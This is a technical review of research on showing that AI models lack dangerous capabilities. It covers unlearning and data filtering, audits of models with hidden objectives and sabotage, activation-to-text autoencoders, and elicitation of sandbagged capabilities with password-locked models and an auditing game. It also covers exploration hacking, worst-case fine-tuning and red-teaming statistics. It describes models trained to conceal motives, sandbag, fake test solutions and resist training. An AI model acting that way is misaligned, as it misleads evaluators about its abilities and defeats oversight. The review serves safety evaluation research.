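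O'Brien and colleagues first had to fix the test, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the public WMDP biology questions, against 25% for guessing. They dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the answer options alone. They also made a version that measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, without showing it the options together. The filtered models scored at about chance on that version.

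Researchers then tried to restore the knowledge through further training. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of the relevant biology, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. Training on Wikipedia articles left their scores unchanged. Training on the same articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, scrambles a trained model's activations on dangerous text.

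The Wikipedia result is more informative about whether the capability is absent. If a model recovers the capability after training on the missing subject, the training may have taught the subject or revealed existing knowledge. Training on unrelated text teaches the model little about the subject, so a recovery would suggest the model already had the knowledge. The filtered models did not recover the capability after this training, but the scrambled models did.

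The filtered models are the best examples so far of models that lack a body of knowledge, but the gap is narrow. O'Brien's team wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer given a paper's abstract, and the filtered models did well when they had the abstract. They could evidently follow the biology once given the facts. If so, a probe for the topic would probably detect it whenever the prompt discussed it. A claim that such a model cannot help would have to exclude cases where it has search tools or uploaded documents.

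The team suspects that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of the training documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity. It would therefore probably not remove a skill that combines ordinary chemistry with careful planning, both of which developers would want the model to keep. Someone with good data could also run 10,000 training steps without much difficulty. The main obstacle may be getting the data. WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to create, and a genuinely dangerous equivalent would be harder to assemble.

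O'Brien and colleagues also point out that few people have studied how deep ignorance differs from shallow ignorance inside a network. An evaluator could use their models to study this by training the same probe design on the unfiltered model, the filtered one and a scrambled one. If the probe succeeded equally on the filtered and unfiltered models, it would be detecting the topic rather than the model's knowledge of it. Retraining can restore the scrambled model's knowledge, so if the probe failed on that model, its negative results would deserve little trust.

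### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

Researchers have tested targeted inspection most thoroughly on model organisms, which are models with a hidden property that the experimenters know. In 2025 Anthropic researchers including Marks gave four teams such a model without telling them what was wrong with it. The researchers had trained the model on invented documents about a supposed Oxford paper that listed 52 biases of reward models (the systems that score a model's answers during training), such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why. The teams had to discover that the model was exploiting known flaws in its own scoring system.

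*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) notes that three of the four teams succeeded. Those three could inspect the model and its training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. Some of the teams used SAEs, but interpretability may not explain the difference. Marks later said that semantic search, which finds training documents by meaning, was a good baseline in the same exercise. In a follow-up, AI agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the incriminating documents and failed with one trained on data that excluded them. The SAE may have worked largely as a way of searching those documents, which would not help find a dangerous ability that has no obvious source in the training documents.

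AuditBench allows a broader comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools, then made ten guesses about the behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, the ten guesses included the right behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58% and needed no access to the model's internals. It used a second model to write varied openings for the investigated model to continue.

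Tools that read or changed activations helped on some models and hurt on others. They raised the agent's success rate from 40% to 47% on average on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had weaker training against confessing. With stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by about four points. SAEs gave little benefit overall. In one exception, a model with a hidden scepticism about AI regulation, they increased the agent's successes from one run in 16 to eight by drawing its attention to features for governance and criticism of government. A search can also miss evidence that the tool has found. In another model, SAEs picked out features for the format of programming problems, a clue to the model's habit of faking solutions to pass tests, but the agent did not follow it up.

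All 56 models had a planted behaviour, and the agent had to make ten guesses every time. It could not report that a model was clean, and nine wrong guesses did not lower its score if the tenth was right. The study shows which tools find planted behaviours more often, but it provides almost no evidence of how often they would raise a false alarm on a clean model. One result suggests that false alarms could be common. When the researchers pushed a model's activations towards honesty, it often reported faults it did not have.

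In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a human auditor with an automated assistant examined three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two clean models, and classified all five correctly. The audit was behavioural, and the saboteurs made no special effort to hide. Two clean models are also too few to show how often the method wrongly flags clean models. If it did so with probability $p$, it would pass both with probability $(1-p)^2$, which is still about 5% when $p$ is 78%. The auditor was more than 97% sure about the saboteurs but less sure about the clean models, finding some worrying signs in them and putting the chance of sabotage below 50%.

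In all these exercises, auditors looked for a behaviour or a motive. None had to decide whether a model could perform a dangerous task, and that ability may leave less trace in ordinary conversation than, for example, a preference for chocolate.

### Turning activations into text

Probes need a target and SAE features need labels. A newer method produces descriptions directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation $h$ and writes a short text $z$ about it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average of

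$$\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2,$$

where $R(z)$ is the rebuilt activation. This is the reconstruction error of an SAE, with a paragraph of English in place of a list of active features.

The formula doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by another model, so that they would start with ordinary prose, and used a penalty to keep them from drifting too far. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so the copies do not seem to rely on a private code. The finished autoencoders explained 60–80% of the variance.

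*Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a test on the model with the hidden objective. An AI auditor without access to the training data found the model's underlying motive in 12–15% of runs when it could use the autoencoder. Without the autoencoder, it found the motive in under 3% of runs, even when it had other interpretability tools. The autoencoder was not trained on the invented documents, although it began as a copy of a model that was. Its output sometimes named the fictional Oxford study.

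This is real progress in finding hidden motives, but the method is still poor at ruling one out, since at least 85% of the runs missed one that was certainly there. The setting was also favourable, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model bias. The output of autoencoders trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not the idea that connected them. An evaluator with an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose, and could miss a hidden motive by reading the wrong one.

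The descriptions also make false claims about the model's input text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly level throughout training. One description of a rhyme about a carrot mentioned a white jacket that was not in the prompt. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur over several tokens are more often true. Claims about the model's unstated reasoning can't be checked against the prompt, so the researchers look for support from other methods. In one test they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout a description, rebuilt the activation from the edited text and used the difference to steer the model. The rhyme changed as predicted about half the time.

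Their best-controlled experiment looked for signs that the model recognised a test without saying so. The descriptions showed such signs on 26% of problems in a well-known coding benchmark and on less than 1% of real conversations with users. The method also flagged two of 50 transcripts of internal coding work, and both were conversations about designing tests. Checking real use gives some idea of the false-alarm rate, which most audits of planted behaviours don't provide. The method also missed cases. In a scenario that tempts the model to commit blackmail, it flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which the model openly said it suspected a test, partly because the researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long.

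Reading every token would take a lot of compute, because the verbalizer needs about 500 tokens to describe each activation. This makes it impractical for transcripts much longer than 10,000 tokens. The verbalizer may also be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a planted backdoor, which other tools can sometimes detect.

A more basic limit on using descriptions to show that an ability is absent is that each one covers only what one activation encodes while the model reads one text. If the text does not call on the ability, there may be nothing to describe. The evaluator therefore needs prompts that require the ability, and the model's answers to those prompts are also evidence. The descriptions would add most when they disagree with the answers, for example if a model fails a chemistry question while the descriptions repeatedly mention the right answer. That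 would suggest sandbagging, though the verbalizer could also have supplied the answer from its own training, which covers whatever chemistry the original model learned.

### Examples that nobody can label with confidence

A detector of concealment needs testing on cases where the truth is known. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers do not yet have such cases for strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. To label a transcript as deceptive, researchers must know what the model believed and intended.

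They describe three ways the labels go wrong. A model's misleading behaviour may be a reflex, like a stick insect's camouflage. A model told to play a liar may just be following instructions. A prompt meant to make the model lie may instead change what it believes, so that its false statement is sincere. In one of their examples, a model was trained to judge loan applications, with rewards for favouring some nationalities and penalties for mentioning nationality. It learned to write more critical summaries of the disfavoured applicants. Its outputs alone don't show whether it was planning to fool its monitor or had simply picked up a habit of describing some people more harshly.

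This matters for sandbagging because the usual test cases are "model organisms", models trained to fail on cue. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have no intention of misleading Alice. A probe that detects this trained response could miss a model that fails because it has worked out that failing would be useful. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda consider model organisms promising, but think that the same questions about belief and motive apply to them. They have similar reservations about labels taken from a model's written reasoning, which work for current models but may not work for later ones.

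Capabilities are easier to label than intentions when a model succeeds, because completing the task under fair conditions shows that it has the capability, whatever it intended. Failures are harder to label, because a model that fails may be unable, unwilling or badly prompted. If the evaluator labels all three "unable", the probe will learn from false labels, and a test that uses the same labels will score its errors as correct. Filtered models supply better negative examples, but the ones O'Brien's team made are small, have had no training as chat assistants and are well behind other models of their size. A probe that classifies them correctly has still not been tested on an otherwise capable model that lacks only the dangerous capability.

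## Drawing hidden capabilities out by prompting and training

Researchers can't yet tell reliably from a model's activations why it failed a test. Elicitation is a more direct approach, in which the evaluator improves the prompts, trains the model to do its best and repeats the test. A single success refutes the claim that the model lacks the capability. Continued failure supports the claim only if the methods have good sensitivity, meaning a high probability of finding the capability when the model has it.

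### What each method costs and assumes

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes two common approaches. Developers can prompt a "helpful-only" model, a version that doesn't refuse, and reuse it to test many capabilities. Or they can fine-tune a model for one dangerous task, and do so again for each new task. More specific methods differ in what they require and how they fail:

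| Method | What the evaluator needs | When it misses a capability |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Ordinary access to the model | Nobody thinks of the right prompt |
| Few-shot prompting | Several worked examples to put in the prompt | The model doesn't follow the examples |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The weights and correct demonstrations | Nobody can demonstrate the task well |
| Reinforcement learning | The weights, a way to score answers and many attempts | The model almost never succeeds, so there is nothing to reward |
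| Changing activations or adding noise to weights | Access to the model's internals and many test runs | The change damages the capability, or leaves the suppression in place |

Prompting takes few resources, but there are always more prompts to try. A prompt also must not supply the capability being tested. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of testing whether a model can translate French words, where it is reasonable to ask the model to imitate a professional translator but not to give it a French dictionary.

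Supervised fine-tuning makes the demonstrated answers more probable, so someone has to write them. For a weapons task, that person must be a specialist who can do the dangerous work correctly and is allowed to write it down.

Reinforcement learning only requires someone, or some program, to recognise a good answer. In one common version, the model makes a group of attempts at each task, and training strengthens or weakens attempt $i$ in proportion to

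$$r_i - \bar{r},$$

where $r_i$ is the attempt's reward and $\bar{r}$ is the group's average. If every attempt fails, all these differences are zero and the model learns nothing about how to succeed. With groups of 64 attempts and a success rate of one in 100, nearly half the groups contain a success. At one in 10,000, fewer than one group in 150 does. Reinforcement learning is therefore good at making a model do reliably what it already does occasionally, and poor at finding something it never does.

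### Password-locked models

To measure a method's sensitivity, researchers need models whose hidden capabilities they already know. Greenblatt's team made such models by training them to answer well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. The password showed the team what a model could do, and they then tried to recover that performance without it.

Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as computer programs and worked mathematics. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, probably because each answer contains much less information. Training on one subject usually recovered performance on the others, even when each had its own password.

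Greenblatt and colleagues found that demonstrations from a weaker model were less effective. The locked model did better than the weaker model but often stayed well below its own hidden level, however many demonstrations they added. This is a problem when a model may be better at a task than anyone available to demonstrate it. They point out that this limitation weakens a 2024 evaluation in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that another team has since recovered almost all the hidden performance of such models by fine-tuning on a weak model's work and then using the weak model to score answers in reinforcement learning.

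In Greenblatt's experiments, how well reinforcement learning worked depended on how well the locked model performed at the start. In coding, the model that it imitated sometimes succeeded. The researchers had the locked model write 640 answers, trained it on the best 64 and repeated this 50 times, which recovered most of the hidden performance. The method worked less well in mathematics, where the imitated model was very bad, and it failed on a model locked to produce random text.

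Locking a model by fine-tuning may change it only superficially, so that more fine-tuning easily reverses the change. To check this, the team trained tiny models on an artificial task, locking some from the start and others afterwards. The models locked from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, but that was still a small number.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) made locked models more resistant to elicitation by adding circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations. According to a summary in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), fine-tuning could still recover the hidden capabilities. Steering, which pushes activations in a chosen direction, failed on these models.

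In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tried several methods on four models of these kinds. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after each method. Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's answer for it. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights.

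| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, chat | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Five worked examples | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Noise in the weights | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
| Trained changes to selected attention heads | 52 | 52 | 57 | 39 |

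No method was best on every model. The password-locked chat model scored 51% with five examples in the prompt but only about 20% with fine-tuning alone. On the circuit-broken base model, the five examples did much worse than fine-tuning. An evaluator who wants to claim that a capability is absent should therefore try several methods on every model and use the highest score.

### Switching off attention heads

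Niyigaba and colleagues developed the method behind the last row of the table. They gave a model 400 multiple-choice questions, once with a prompt asking for correct answers and once with a prompt telling it to underperform. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that bring in information from other tokens. The researchers treated two heads as connected if their outputs varied together from question to question, and kept the strongest quarter of the connections.

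Under the sandbagging prompt, heads had fewer connections within their usual groups. This held for all four models and all four ways of forming the groups, though the differences were only 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points. The team then switched off the heads that had lost the most connections. This raised scores under the sandbagging prompt by more than switching off the same number of random heads did on average. Scores under the honest prompt fell by at most 1.25 points.

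Switching off the selected heads worked especially well in combination with other methods. Llama 3.3 70B, told to sandbag, scored 16.5% on a general-knowledge test. Five worked examples raised this to 20%, and switching off the heads as well raised it to 47%. When the team instead trained small changes to those heads on correct answers, the model reached 77%. LoRA reached 74%, but its scores varied much more between runs.

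These are useful gains, but the prompted models were easy to catch. Guessing on a test with four options gives 25%, so a model that scores 16.5% must recognise many of the right answers to avoid them. Llama scored 6.5% on a science test. An evaluator would already know from these scores that the model was hiding something, whereas a more careful sandbagger would imitate an honest but weaker model.

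### The sandbagging game

In most elicitation experiments, the researchers know that the model is hiding something. Taylor and colleagues, most of whom worked at the UK AI Security Institute, wanted to see how investigators would do when they didn't know whether a model was hiding anything. A red team prepared five models for the final game. Two were sandbaggers made from Llama 3.3 70B. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and Oak underperformed on a single kind of task. The other three, made from different models, were benign. The red team also gave some models of both kinds odd but harmless habits to confuse the investigators.

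The rules required each sandbagger to score at least ten percentage points higher on some test when it received its password. The red team's changes could lower a benign model's score by no more than five points. The investigators, a blue team of three or four people, could compare each model with a small model they knew to be honest. To win, they had to assign each sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and each benign model no more than 50%.

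They had 160 person-hours for the first phase, in which they could not train the models, and another 80 for the second, in which they could. Their stated confidence that each model was sandbagging was:

| Model | Truth | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on one kind of task | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
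| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

They classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, they were confident that Cedar was the only model that should be deployed. They probably exaggerated their confidence somewhat to meet the conditions for winning.

In that phase the investigators mostly read transcripts and tried prompts. The red team had trained Cedar to imitate an ordinary weaker model, so its mistakes looked like that model's. Prompts that raised the sandbaggers' scores often raised the benign models' scores just as much, and even irrelevant prompts could do this. Yew was the small honest model the investigators already had for comparison, with extra layers that did nothing. They expected more from a model of its apparent size, so they took its ordinary failures as signs of sandbagging.

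The investigators also trained linear probes on activations recorded while a model played an honest or a dishonest character. These probes gave Cedar high deception scores on many tests, and later analysis showed that the scores fell when the researchers supplied the password. The investigators would have done better to trust the probes on Cedar, but the probes did not work on Oak, and harmless habits of phrasing set off false alarms in two of the models. Because the investigators could not reliably tell false alarms from real ones, they relied mainly on prompting.

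In the second phase, for each test they tried, the blue team took one transcript of a stronger model solving a problem, trained the suspect model on it many times over and kept the best result. Cedar improved sharply on several tests, which convinced them that it was sandbagging. They had no time to train Oak on the kind of task where it was underperforming, and training on other tasks made no difference there, so they wrongly cleared it. After the game, the researchers trained Oak on one demonstration of that kind of task, and its score rose by about 35 points. A single correct demonstration of the right task restored full performance in both sandbaggers, though the blue team saw this in only one.

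Some benign models improved as well. Baobab gained ten points on a science test, so the investigators kept suspecting it. The small honest model gained ten points on a reasoning test, which reduced their confidence in the method.

Other kinds of training were less effective. Training the models not to refuse harmful requests did not raise any model's scores. Training on demonstrations of one task usually helped Cedar on other tasks, but it did not help Oak on the task it was failing.

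Taylor's team tried SAEs only after learning which models were sandbagging, and only on the two sandbaggers, for which a public dictionary was available. Some of the most active features were for programming errors, hedging and refusal. But in the original, honest Llama model, the most active feature during the tests was labelled as explaining why the assistant could not fulfil an unethical request, although the model refused nothing. Someone who didn't know this model was honest could easily have mistaken that for evidence of sandbagging. The researchers remained divided over whether SAEs would have helped the blue team.

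After the game, they also tested adding noise to the models' weights. On tasks where a model was sandbagging, the best level of noise multiplied its score by 1.09 on average, compared with 1.04 on tasks where it was performing well. That difference is too small and inconsistent to identify a sandbagger.

The blue team did better in an earlier trial game, catching one of two simpler sandbaggers in 40 person-hours and accusing no benign model. Even including that game, the evidence comes from only ten models and one group of investigators, too few to estimate how often any method works. The red team also trained the sandbagging into the models directly. A model that sandbagged for its own reasons might reveal the sandbagging by reasoning about it in writing, or it might actively resist training.

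### Removing sandbagging without detecting it

Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. To detect it, an investigator must explain why a score rose after training, because benign models can improve too. To remove it, the investigator only has to get the model to perform at its true level.

To show that a model lacks a capability, it may be enough to train away any sandbagging without detecting whether it occurred. Suppose an evaluator trains a model on demonstrations of every task in a test, and the model still scores well below the level that would be dangerous. Sandbagging is then much less likely to explain the low score, even if the model was sandbagging before training. If a benign model improves, the evaluator gets a better estimate of its ability rather than a false alarm. A developer would still want to know about sandbagging, since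 a model that hides one thing may hide others.

This approach depends on having demonstrations of the right task. Evaluators often substitute harmless proxy tasks for dangerous ones, but a selective sandbagger like Oak could do its best on the proxies and underperform only on the dangerous ones. Evaluators also can't safely assume that a helpful-only model is showing its full ability, since training against refusal recovered no hidden ability in the game.

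Real sandbagging might also be harder to remove than planted sandbagging. O'Brien and colleagues note that safety training has generally withstood no more than a few dozen steps of adversarial fine-tuning, and planted sandbagging may be similarly fragile. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* suggests that such model organisms may be "shallow" in a way that real cases would not be. The probe results could be too optimistic for a similar reason. *The Model Organism Lottery*, by Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues, investigates whether behaviours added by later fine-tuning are unrealistically easy for interpretability tools to find.

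Some models are more resistant. Finke and colleagues found that light training, even on unrelated text, removed the sandbagging from most earlier model organisms, while their own withstood more training before it too stopped sandbagging. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to resist reinforcement learning by avoiding the successful attempts it needs, and some of these models did resist it. Fine-tuning on demonstrations quickly recovered the capability, and fairly simple monitoring could detect the models. These results suggest that fine-tuning on demonstrations is more dependable than reinforcement learning, but evaluators may have only reinforcement learning for tasks that nobody can demonstrate.

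### Revealing a capability or teaching it

If a model succeeds after training, the training may have revealed an ability it already had or taught it a new one. In the sandbagging game, training on one demonstration of noughts and crosses brought most models close to a perfect score. But the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves it had just seen, and its score is very weak evidence of what it could do before. Oak gained about 35 points from one demonstration but only 13 from its password, so its training must have done more than undo the sandbagging.

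The type of training alone doesn't establish whether a capability was drawn out or newly created. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that good demonstrations can teach a model things it would never have produced, while reinforcement learning that keeps a model close to its starting point may only strengthen what it already does.

The number of examples is more informative. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, start from the problem that a hidden capability and an absent one can produce the same score before training. They propose measuring how much useful information the model absorbs during training:

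$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\ell_i - L).$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the model's loss on example $i$ just before it trains on that example, and $L$ is the finished model's average loss on new examples. The total is in bits if both losses are in bits.

Suppose a model starts by guessing on four-option questions, for a loss of two bits per question, and training on 1,000 questions lowers the loss to 0.1 bits. If the model already had the relevant knowledge and the first example drew it out, the loss above that final level totals only 1.9 bits over the whole of training. If the model learned gradually, so that the loss fell in a straight line, the excess averages 0.95 bits per question and totals about 950 bits.

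Experiments show a similar contrast between drawing out an existing capability and teaching a new one. *Bits That Count*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that when a model already has a capability, a few bits in a single example can often draw out much of its best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, from 2025, reports that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the performance missing from a pretrained model. Changes this small are very unlikely to contain a whole new skill.

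But fast improvement can still come from teaching, if the model lacked only one fact or rule. The noughts-and-crosses result needed just one example. Slow improvement doesn't prove the capability was absent either, since the models that Greenblatt's team locked from the start took more examples to unlock. Donoway and colleagues add that a model may improve early in training just by learning the required answer format. They also show that learning about rare inputs adds little to the total, so a model could acquire a rare dangerous skill and still have a small total on a broad test.

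Control models help to separate these cases. An evaluator can give the same demonstrations to a model of similar general ability that certainly lacks the relevant knowledge, such as one trained on filtered data. If both models improve equally, the demonstrations probably taught the skill. If only the suspect model improves, they probably drew out a capability it already had. The small honest model in the sandbagging game was partly such a control. It gained ten points, so a rise of that size was weak evidence of sandbagging.

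If a model regains a capability after training on unrelated text, as the models made to forget did, that is another sign of hidden knowledge. Greenblatt and colleagues saw something similar when they fine-tuned their locked models on the weak model's poor answers. Scores rose slightly on two of the four tasks.

If users cannot fine-tune a model, an ability that it acquires only after training on hundreds of specialist demonstrations does not refute a claim about the original model. If users can fine-tune it, the ability does refute the claim, whether training created the ability or drew it out, as long as the training stayed within the limits that the claim sets.

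### Worst-case fine-tuning

OpenAI applied this approach in 2025 before it released the weights of its language model gpt-oss-120b, which allowed anyone to download and modify it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, specialist data and at least a million dollars to spend on computing. This attacker could train the model much further but could not build a comparable one from scratch.

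The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero while largely preserving its other abilities. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and to answer questions from a mixture of public, internal and artificial datasets. The released model scored zero on one set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused every time, while the fine-tuned version scored higher than human experts. Anyone who tested only the released version could have mistaken its refusals for inability.

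The fine-tuned model was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the team had trained it specifically for this. OpenAI's o3, with its refusals also removed, did better on all but one of the internal biology tests, where it scored one point lower. On tests run with SecureBio, an outside organisation, the two models scored about the same. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold, the lower of its two danger levels. The case for gpt-oss therefore depended partly on the judgement about o3 and on whether these tests rank models correctly.

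In cybersecurity, the team trained the model on 264 hacking challenges. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. Without hints, it solved none of the harder tests, which simulate attacks on a network. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up too soon, rather than a lack of specialist knowledge. Fine-tuning on successful solutions and having the model choose among several possible next steps each added no more than four points.

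OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in either area. This is much better evidence than a test of the released model alone. It applies to a specified kind of attacker, and OpenAI tried hard to prove itself wrong.

Wallace and colleagues describe several ways they may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve. Their training sets were fairly small and missed some skills. Their software for running the model was simple, and other researchers had obtained better results by dividing work among several agents. OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of the original training data, and the team did not try adding it back. An attacker might gain more from that material than from reinforcement learning, because many harmful abilities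 depend on knowledge as well as reasoning.

The team also relied mainly on reinforcement learning, which a sandbagging model might resist. Jang and colleagues simulated the biology part of OpenAI's procedure on models they had trained to resist it, and reinforcement learning failed to recover the hidden ability. There is no sign that gpt-oss behaved this way, and its biology scores rose substantially during training. But if a future model's scores did not rise, an evaluator would need to try fine-tuning it on demonstrations before concluding that it had no hidden ability.

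## What a clean red-teaming record supports

Much of the evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability comes from testers who attacked it through its inputs and outputs and failed to make it do the dangerous task. This is simpler than fine-tuning the model for the task, which requires the weights, specialist data and a good deal of time. Concluding from the testers' failures that the model cannot do the task takes two inferences. The first is statistical: a run of failures suggests that attempts of that kind have a low success rate. The second is that the attempts real attackers make will fail too, and more testing of the same kind does nothing to justify it.

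### What the numbers allow

If $n$ independent attempts produce no successes, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about $3/n$, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Ten thousand clean attempts are therefore compatible with a success rate of 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a million attempts of the same kind by users would produce about 300 successes.

The calculation also works in the other direction. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of seeing at least one success in $N$ attempts is

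$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

For a task that the model solves once in 100,000 attempts, this gives:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 95% |

If a model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, a tester who makes 1,000 attempts will report a clean record about 99% of the time. How much this matters depends partly on whether an attacker can recognise success. A program can check 100,000 attempts to break into a computer and keep the one that works, but a novice with 100,000 laboratory protocols, one of them correct, is not much better off without a way to tell which one it is.

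Testers who vary the prompt but don't repeat it can also miss rare harmful answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small models 10,000 times each, without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it sampled at random, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%. Most of these answers reflected a failure to refuse rather than unusual skill (one request was for a phishing email), so they show that testing each prompt once can make a model that usually refuses look like one that always does.

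### How the assumptions fail

The rule of three assumes that the attempts are independent, the grading is correct, and testers and attackers draw their attempts from the same distribution. Applying the result to real attackers also requires assuming that the testers were at least as capable as those attackers.

Attempts that resemble one another aren't independent. Suppose 10,000 attempts consist of 100 prompts with 100 samples each. If each prompt either always works or never does, the repeats add nothing, and the record counts as only 100 attempts. The bound then rises from 0.03% to 3%. Real cases lie somewhere in between, but Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording of a prompt could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

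A grader can miss successes or raise false alarms. If it recognises only half of the successes, the bound doubles. False alarms matter when successes are rare. With 10,000 samples per request, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would wrongly flag at least one answer to 63% of requests. Judging errors could therefore explain part of the rise that Angell's team saw.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) allowed for an imperfect audit in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 samples of real ChatGPT use and assumed that their audit would catch any kind that occurred at least ten times. Allowing for up to ten unknown kinds, they could exclude rates above 0.00286%, or about $20/n$. The rule of three would have given a bound of 0.0004%, because it assumes that the auditor notices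 even a single occurrence. The looser bound still depends on the audit being as sensitive as they assumed, and their evidence for that is one fairly common behaviour that it would have caught.

The distribution of attempts changes even among ordinary users. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's time in service than between models. Attackers are harder to sample because they look for whatever works. If one of them posts a successful prompt online, the success rate for everyone else can quickly rise.

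Tester ability may be the most serious problem, because the record doesn't show how skilled the testers were. A thousand failed attempts by people who know little virology mostly show what such people can get from the model. Even skilled testers can misread what they see. In the sandbagging game, investigators who relied mainly on prompting misjudged four models out of five.

### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

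Some failed attempts come closer to working than others, so an evaluator with 1,000 failures can learn from how close each one came. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used these differences to predict the worst failures in a large deployment from a small test. For each query, they measured the elicitation probability $p$, the chance that the query produces a given dangerous output. They could calculate $p$ for a particular output sentence from the model's token probabilities, even when $p$ was far too small for the sentence to show up in sampling.

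They then turned each probability into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, and fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores:

$$\log \frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b,$$

where $\psi_n$ is the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, and $a$ and $b$ are the fitted constants. The line implies that $-\log p$ for the most dangerous query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, suppose the most dangerous of 100 queries has a probability of $10^{-8}$ and the most dangerous of 1,000 has $10^{-6}$. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter. Shrinking it by another quarter gives $10^{-4.5}$ for 10,000 queries, and doing so again gives about $10^{-3.4}$, or one in 2,400, for 100,000.

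Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth in 72% of cases, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more. Underestimates give false reassurance, and the method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

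This method clearly improves on counting failures, but it doesn't easily support a claim that a capability is absent. Most of the tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence that the model had learned to withhold. A long technical task has many acceptable answers, and a tiny probability for any one of them may reflect chance rather than skill. The method also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones's team checked the method on deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test, but real deployments may involve billions of queries.

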